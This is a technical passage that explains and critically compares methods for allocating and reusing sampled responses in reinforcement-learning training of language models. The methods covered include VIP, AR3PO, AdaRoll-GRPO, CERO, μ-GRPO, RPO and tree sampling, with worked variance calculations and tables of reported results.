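For RLOO with rewards of 1 and −1, VIP estimates the noise from a prompt with $n$ responses as

$$\operatorname{Var}=\frac{4\sigma_Z^2\,p(1-p)}{n-1}$$

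where $\sigma_Z^2$ is the variance of the length of a response's score gradient after division by the number of tokens. This formula replaces each gradient with its length and assumes that the length is uncorrelated with the reward. VIP also assumes that $\sigma_Z^2$ is the same for every prompt. These are strong simplifications, but the earlier error formula also gives noise proportional to $1/(n-1)$ when $c_2=c_3$, which was nearly true in the measurements by Gong and colleagues.

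To minimise the sum of these variances for a fixed total, the program needs the last response to each prompt to reduce the noise by about the same amount. This gives

$$n=1+\sqrt{\frac{4\sigma_Z^2\,p(1-p)}{\lambda}}$$

where the program chooses $\lambda$ so that the numbers add up to the budget. Beyond the first response, each prompt's share is proportional to $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. VIP also sets a minimum of at least three responses and a maximum.

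Suppose two prompts with success rates of 0.5 and 0.05 share a budget of 16 responses. The square roots of p(1 − p), where p is the success rate, are 0.50 and 0.22. Each prompt first gets one response. Dividing the remaining 14 in the ratio of the square roots brings the totals to 10.75 and 5.25, which VIP's rounding rule turns into 11 and 5.

The answer reverses if the aim is coverage, meaning that as many prompts as possible should produce a mixed group:

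| Aim | Responses at $p=0.5$ | Responses at $p=0.05$ | Total noise, relative to equal split | Chance that the hard prompt's group is mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split | 8 | 8 | 1.00 | 34% |
| Least noise (VIP) | 11 | 5 | 0.87 | 23% |
| Most mixed groups | 6 | 10 | 1.30 | 40% |

VIP gives the hard prompt fewer responses because its rewards vary less. In most of its groups, every response gets the same reward, so those groups add no noise to the gradient. But extra responses improve coverage more on the hard prompt. The sixth response to the easier prompt brings its chance of a mixed group to 97%, so further responses add little, while each extra response to the hard prompt adds about three percentage points. The hard prompt would need 14 responses for an even chance of at least one correct answer.

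Reducing noise makes sense if the hard prompts require much the same skills as the others, but if they require skills that the model can't learn from the other prompts, generating 11 responses to the easier prompt is mostly a waste.

VIP's predictor can leave hard prompts with even fewer responses because it treats the observed success rate as exact, even when that rate comes from only five responses. If all five are wrong, the prediction falls to the lowest value allowed, and VIP allocates few responses to the prompt next time unless results on similar prompts raise its prediction.

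Nguyen and colleagues trained three models on the DAPO problems. VIP produced one of its largest improvements when they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model using RLOO with an average of eight responses per prompt. Single-attempt accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 3.4% to 9.7%. But the 3.4% baseline looks unusually weak, because Dr. GRPO reached 7.9% without VIP, and its update differs from RLOO's only by a constant factor when every prompt gets eight responses. With VIP, Dr. GRPO reached 9.2%. A rule that allocated the budget according to inverse accuracy, using the same predictor, raised RLOO's accuracy to 6.8%.

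Some results got worse with VIP, although Nguyen and colleagues call the improvements consistent. With the 7-billion-parameter model and RLOO at the same budget, the share of AIME 2025 problems solved at least once in 32 attempts fell from 45% to 34%. VIP's calculations add only about 1% to training time.

### Deciding as the results come in

AR3PO, the method from Zhang and colleagues, adjusts the number of responses per prompt without needing a prediction. It generates four responses to each prompt, then four more only if none is correct. With Qwen2.5-7B, this lowered the average number of responses per prompt from 8 to 5.7 and generation time from about 250 to 200 seconds per step. Average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks was 43.1%, compared with 42.2% for GRPO and 42.9% for DAPO.

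AR3PO's advertised saving of up to 4.2 times is relative to DAPO, which generated responses to 1,536 prompts for each batch of 512. The saving depends on that number, and 1,024 prompts would have been enough to fill the batch if half of the groups were silent. Compared with GRPO, AR3PO generated 29% fewer responses.

Stopping at the first success makes silent groups more common on easy prompts. At a success rate of 95%, the first four responses are all correct 81% of the time, so AR3PO stops without any mistake to learn from. A group of eight would be silent only 66% of the time. The stopping rule also biases the group mean, because the group grows only after failures. At a success rate of 5%, the average group mean is 7.0% before any old responses are reused.

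AdaRoll-GRPO (Moradi Kalarde, Toroghi and colleagues, 2026, *Bayes-Adaptive MDPs for Rollout Allocation to Enhance GRPO Training*) chooses which prompt to sample next after every response. It estimates each prompt's success rate with a Beta distribution that depends only on the numbers of correct and incorrect responses so far. Before training, it works backwards from the end of the budget to find the best choice for every possible combination of results, and stores the choices in a table. The main version maximises the smallest reward variance among the prompts, so it moves responses from prompts of medium difficulty to very easy and very hard ones, the opposite of VIP.

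The table grows quickly with the number of prompts and responses. With four prompts and 16 responses, there are about 735,000 possible combinations. With 32 prompts and 256 responses, no computer could store them all, so a large batch would have to be split into many small ones with separate budgets. Waiting for each result before starting the next response also makes parallel generation harder.

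AdaRoll-GRPO outperformed ordinary GRPO in all 14 combinations of model and dataset, by 0.15 to 11.2 points. The researchers chose the main objective after comparing six candidates on the test results, so these gains are probably somewhat inflated. The largest gain was on CoLoTa, a set of commonsense questions. Judging by the scores, its test set seems to have only about 170 questions.

*Cross-Epoch Adaptive Rollout Optimization for RL Post-Training* (Zong, Wang and Jiang, 2026) introduces CERO, which also uses Beta distributions but keeps them from one pass over the data to the next. It scores each prompt by the expected value of $p(1-p)$, given the results so far. After eight responses, the score is 0.227 for a prompt with four successes and 0.082 for one with none. A prompt the model has never solved keeps some priority because eight failures don't prove that it is impossible.

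CERO allocates a single generation budget across the whole training run. It assigns less value to each additional response to the same prompt and compares that value with a threshold, which rises when training uses the budget too fast. Prompts whose value is above the threshold get the maximum number of responses, and those below it get none. If old results keep their full weight, the estimates will be out of date when the model improves quickly.

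CERO raised average accuracy over four benchmarks by 1.5 to 6.0 points on four models. Zong and colleagues state that it beat GRPO in every comparison, but the 7-billion-parameter model scored 11.9% on AIME 2026 with CERO and 12.5% with GRPO.

| Method | Source of the estimate | Aim | Example result, compared with equal allocation |
|---|---|---|---|
| VIP | Gaussian process over similar prompts | Least noise in the update | Qwen2.5-Math-7B with Dr. GRPO, AIME 2024: 19.0% to 23.7% |
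| AR3PO | First four responses | At least one correct response per prompt | Qwen2.5-7B, four benchmarks: 42.2% to 43.1%, with 29% fewer responses |
| AdaRoll-GRPO | Beta distribution, updated after each response | Highest minimum reward variance | Llama 3.1-8B, MATH: 42.6% to 48.6% |
| CERO | Beta distribution, kept between passes | Most useful variance over the whole run | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, four benchmarks: 29.1% to 30.7% |

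Only AR3PO reduced the number of responses in these experiments. The others used the same budget as their baselines and aimed for higher accuracy.

### Using responses from an older policy

A stored response costs nothing to generate again, but the current policy might no longer write it. *Importance weighting* corrects for this by multiplying each response's contribution by the ratio of its current probability to its original one:

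$$w(o)=\frac{\pi_\theta(o\mid q)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(o\mid q)}=\prod_{t=1}^{|o|}\rho_t$$

A response that is twice as likely under the current policy as under the old one gets twice the weight. As with inclusion probabilities, this weighting makes the average correct, provided the old policy could have generated every response the current one can.

The noise grows quickly with response length. Suppose the token ratios vary independently around 1 with a variance of 0.001, so a typical ratio is about 3% away from 1. The average squared weight for a response of $T$ tokens is then $1.001^T$, which is 2.7 for 1,000 tokens and about 22,000 for 10,000. At 10,000 tokens, a few responses would dominate the update.

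GRPO avoids this by weighting each token by its own ratio and leaving out the ratios of earlier tokens. The weights stay moderate, but the result is biased because it ignores how likely the current policy is to reach that token. If every ratio in a 1,000-token response were 0.99, clipping would affect none of them, although the current policy would be about 23,000 times less likely to write the response.

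AR3PO reuses old responses when all eight new ones are wrong. It replaces one of them with a stored correct response to the same prompt and recomputes the advantages. Zhang and colleagues tried three ways of using the stored response:

| Use of the stored response | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Train on it, with ratios relative to the policy that wrote it | 41.8% |
| Train on it, with ratios relative to the latest sampling policy | 42.8% |
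| Use only its reward, to compute the advantages of the new responses | 43.1% |

The proper ratios gave the worst result, below ordinary GRPO's 42.2%. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to extreme ratios and unstable updates. Recomputing the probabilities under the latest sampling policy makes every ratio start at 1, which is stable but treats the old response as if it were new.

Using only the reward avoids training on old text. Each of the seven remaining wrong responses gets an advantage of −0.38, and the model learns only to make them less likely. This signal is weak on hard prompts. At a success rate of 5%, the mean score gradient of incorrect responses is only a nineteenth as long as that of correct ones, under the conditions discussed earlier. There are also no positive advantages to balance the negative ones, so a gradient component that the wrong responses share doesn't cancel.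 The 0.3-point lead over the second option is too small to show that using only the reward is the best choice.

Reusing stored answers can't help in the first pass, when there are none. After that, it applied to about 10% of prompts and lowered the share of groups without a correct response from about 30% to below 20%.

### Generating for a thousand updates at once

*How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (Tian, Xie and Wei, 2026) tests training on much older responses. The baseline makes four updates per generation phase, while the paper's method, μ-GRPO, makes 1,024, so a run of 4,096 updates needs four generation phases instead of 1,024. The model still generates the same number of responses, and each one still enters one update. μ-GRPO saves time through larger generation batches, more free memory during generation and less switching between phases. The generation software also stores the log-probabilities,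 which removes a separate forward pass.

Without other changes, this lowered Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average accuracy from 47.3% to 41.8%. The usual clipping limits excluded more and more tokens from the update as the policy moved away from the one that generated the responses. Allowing probability ratios of up to 5 restored fast early learning, but accuracy later collapsed.

Tian and colleagues traced the collapse to responses with negative advantages. Repeated updates can make a token in such a response almost impossible, with a ratio below 0.0001. The tokens after it may still have ordinary ratios, so GRPO keeps training on them even though the current policy would almost never reach them. Masking only the almost impossible tokens didn't prevent the collapse, but masking the other tokens that followed the first almost impossible one did. The final method drops the whole negative response if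 any token's ratio falls below the limit.

| Model | Accuracy, GRPO | Accuracy, μ-GRPO | Training time | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 22.6% | 22.9% | 22.7 to 18.6 hours | 1.22 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 29.5% | 29.7% | 20.5 to 12.4 hours | 1.65 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 47.3% | 48.0% | 23.7 to 18.1 hours | 1.31 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 66.1% | 68.6% | 61.9 to 51.3 hours | 1.21 |
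| Qwen3-8B-Base | 50.3% | 48.2% | 58.2 to 25.9 hours | 2.25 |

The average speed-up is 1.53×, lower than the "around 2×" in the abstract. The largest speed-up came with the only loss of accuracy. Each score comes from the checkpoint with the best average on the test benchmarks, which inflates the scores of both methods. On a coding task, μ-GRPO was 2.16 times as fast, with an accuracy of 38.6% compared with 39.3%.

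Old responses do eventually hurt performance. With a single generation phase for all 4,096 updates, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reached 45.7%, compared with 48.0% for four phases. In an asynchronous system, where old responses are unavoidable, the same changes to the update cut training time from 22.3 to 17.4 hours because the training GPUs almost never had to wait.

### Generating only the end of a solution

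*RPO* (Yi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) generates fewer tokens by reusing most of a stored solution. It keeps one earlier response to each prompt, removes a random number of tokens (at most $L$) from the end, and has the model write a group of new endings. It then usually stores the best of the new responses for the next pass.

With $L=300$, a 1.5-billion-parameter model generated 146 tokens per response instead of 2,690. With $L=800$, it generated 382. Training time at $L=800$ fell from 77.3 to 8.4 hours for this model and from 84.5 to 23.5 hours for a 7-billion-parameter one, speed-ups of 9.2 and 3.6 times. The speed-ups would probably be much smaller on most systems. Only one of the eight GPUs generated responses during training, which made generation unusually slow and so increased the benefit of generating fewer tokens.

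When Yi and colleagues made no other changes, average accuracy over six benchmarks fell from 49.1% to 47.5% for the smaller model and from 65.6% to 63.6% for the larger. The new endings follow the same text, so they tend to resemble one another and earn the same reward. Yi and colleagues therefore give shorter correct responses a higher reward, so rewards can differ even when every answer is correct. This raised accuracy to 51.7% and 67.8%, above ordinary GRPO, but the model is then partly learning to be brief. The accuracy runs also set the limit at half the length of the group's shortest response, while the timing runs used a different limit, so the highest accuracy and the largest speed-up come from different experiments.

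The shared beginning also receives almost no training, because when a whole group shares an opening, its contributions to the gradient cancel, apart from the effect of dividing by length. The model therefore practises mainly how to finish solutions, most of which started well. In tests where the stored responses were not updated, the method found correct answers to fewer AIME problems than full generation did. Yi and colleagues report that this gap largely closed after four passes with updated responses.

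### Branching from a shared beginning

In *tree sampling*, the model writes part of a response and then continues it in several different ways. TreePO (Yi and colleagues, 2025) reports faster generation and some improvement in accuracy with one such method. Suppose a group of eight equal-length responses consists of two beginnings with four continuations each, branching halfway through. The model then generates the equivalent of five full responses instead of eight, which saves 37.5% of the tokens. The update can also process each beginning only once, as it can with a shared prompt. The time saved may be smaller, because each response still takes the same number of sequential steps to generate.

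The drawback is that the responses are no longer independent. If a beginning contains a mistake, all four continuations inherit it. Let $u$ be the success rate after a particular beginning. It varies from one beginning to another, with an average of $p$. Two continuations of the same beginning then have rewards with a correlation of

$$r=\frac{\operatorname{Var}(u)}{p(1-p)}$$

and with $k$ continuations per beginning, the variance of the group's mean reward is $1+(k-1)r$ times as large as for independent responses.

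For example, suppose half of all beginnings lead to a correct answer 90% of the time and the other half only 10% of the time. The overall success rate is 50%, and $r$ is $0.16/0.25=0.64$. With four continuations per beginning, the variance is 2.9 times as large, so eight responses estimate the success rate only about as well as 2.7 independent ones. Silent groups become much more common too:

| Eight responses | Full responses' worth of tokens | Silent groups |
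|---|---|---|
| Independent | 8 | 0.8% |
| Two beginnings, four continuations each | 5 | 22% |
| One beginning, eight continuations | 4.5 | 43% |

The ordinary silent-group formula assumes independent responses, so it would predict 0.8% in all three cases. The formula for the best group size makes the same assumption and doesn't apply either. The tree with two beginnings uses 6.4 full responses' worth of tokens per mixed group, compared with 8.1 for independent sampling. It therefore saves 21% of the tokens per mixed group, not 37.5%. With a single beginning, the saving would almost disappear.

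Dependence also affects the baseline. RLOO's update is unbiased because each response's baseline comes from the other responses' rewards, which don't depend on that response. In a tree, responses share a beginning, and their rewards all depend on it. If the program compares only continuations of the same beginning, their advantages cancel on that beginning, and the model doesn't learn whether it was a good one. The model can learn this only if the program compares responses with different beginnings.

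However, this comparison is better than an ordinary one for the tokens after the branch. Given the shared beginning, the continuations are independent, and their average reward estimates $u$, the success rate from that exact point. A good continuation can then receive credit even if its beginning usually leads to a wrong answer. According to Yi and colleagues, SegmentPO (2025) uses subtrees this way to give feedback at each branching point.
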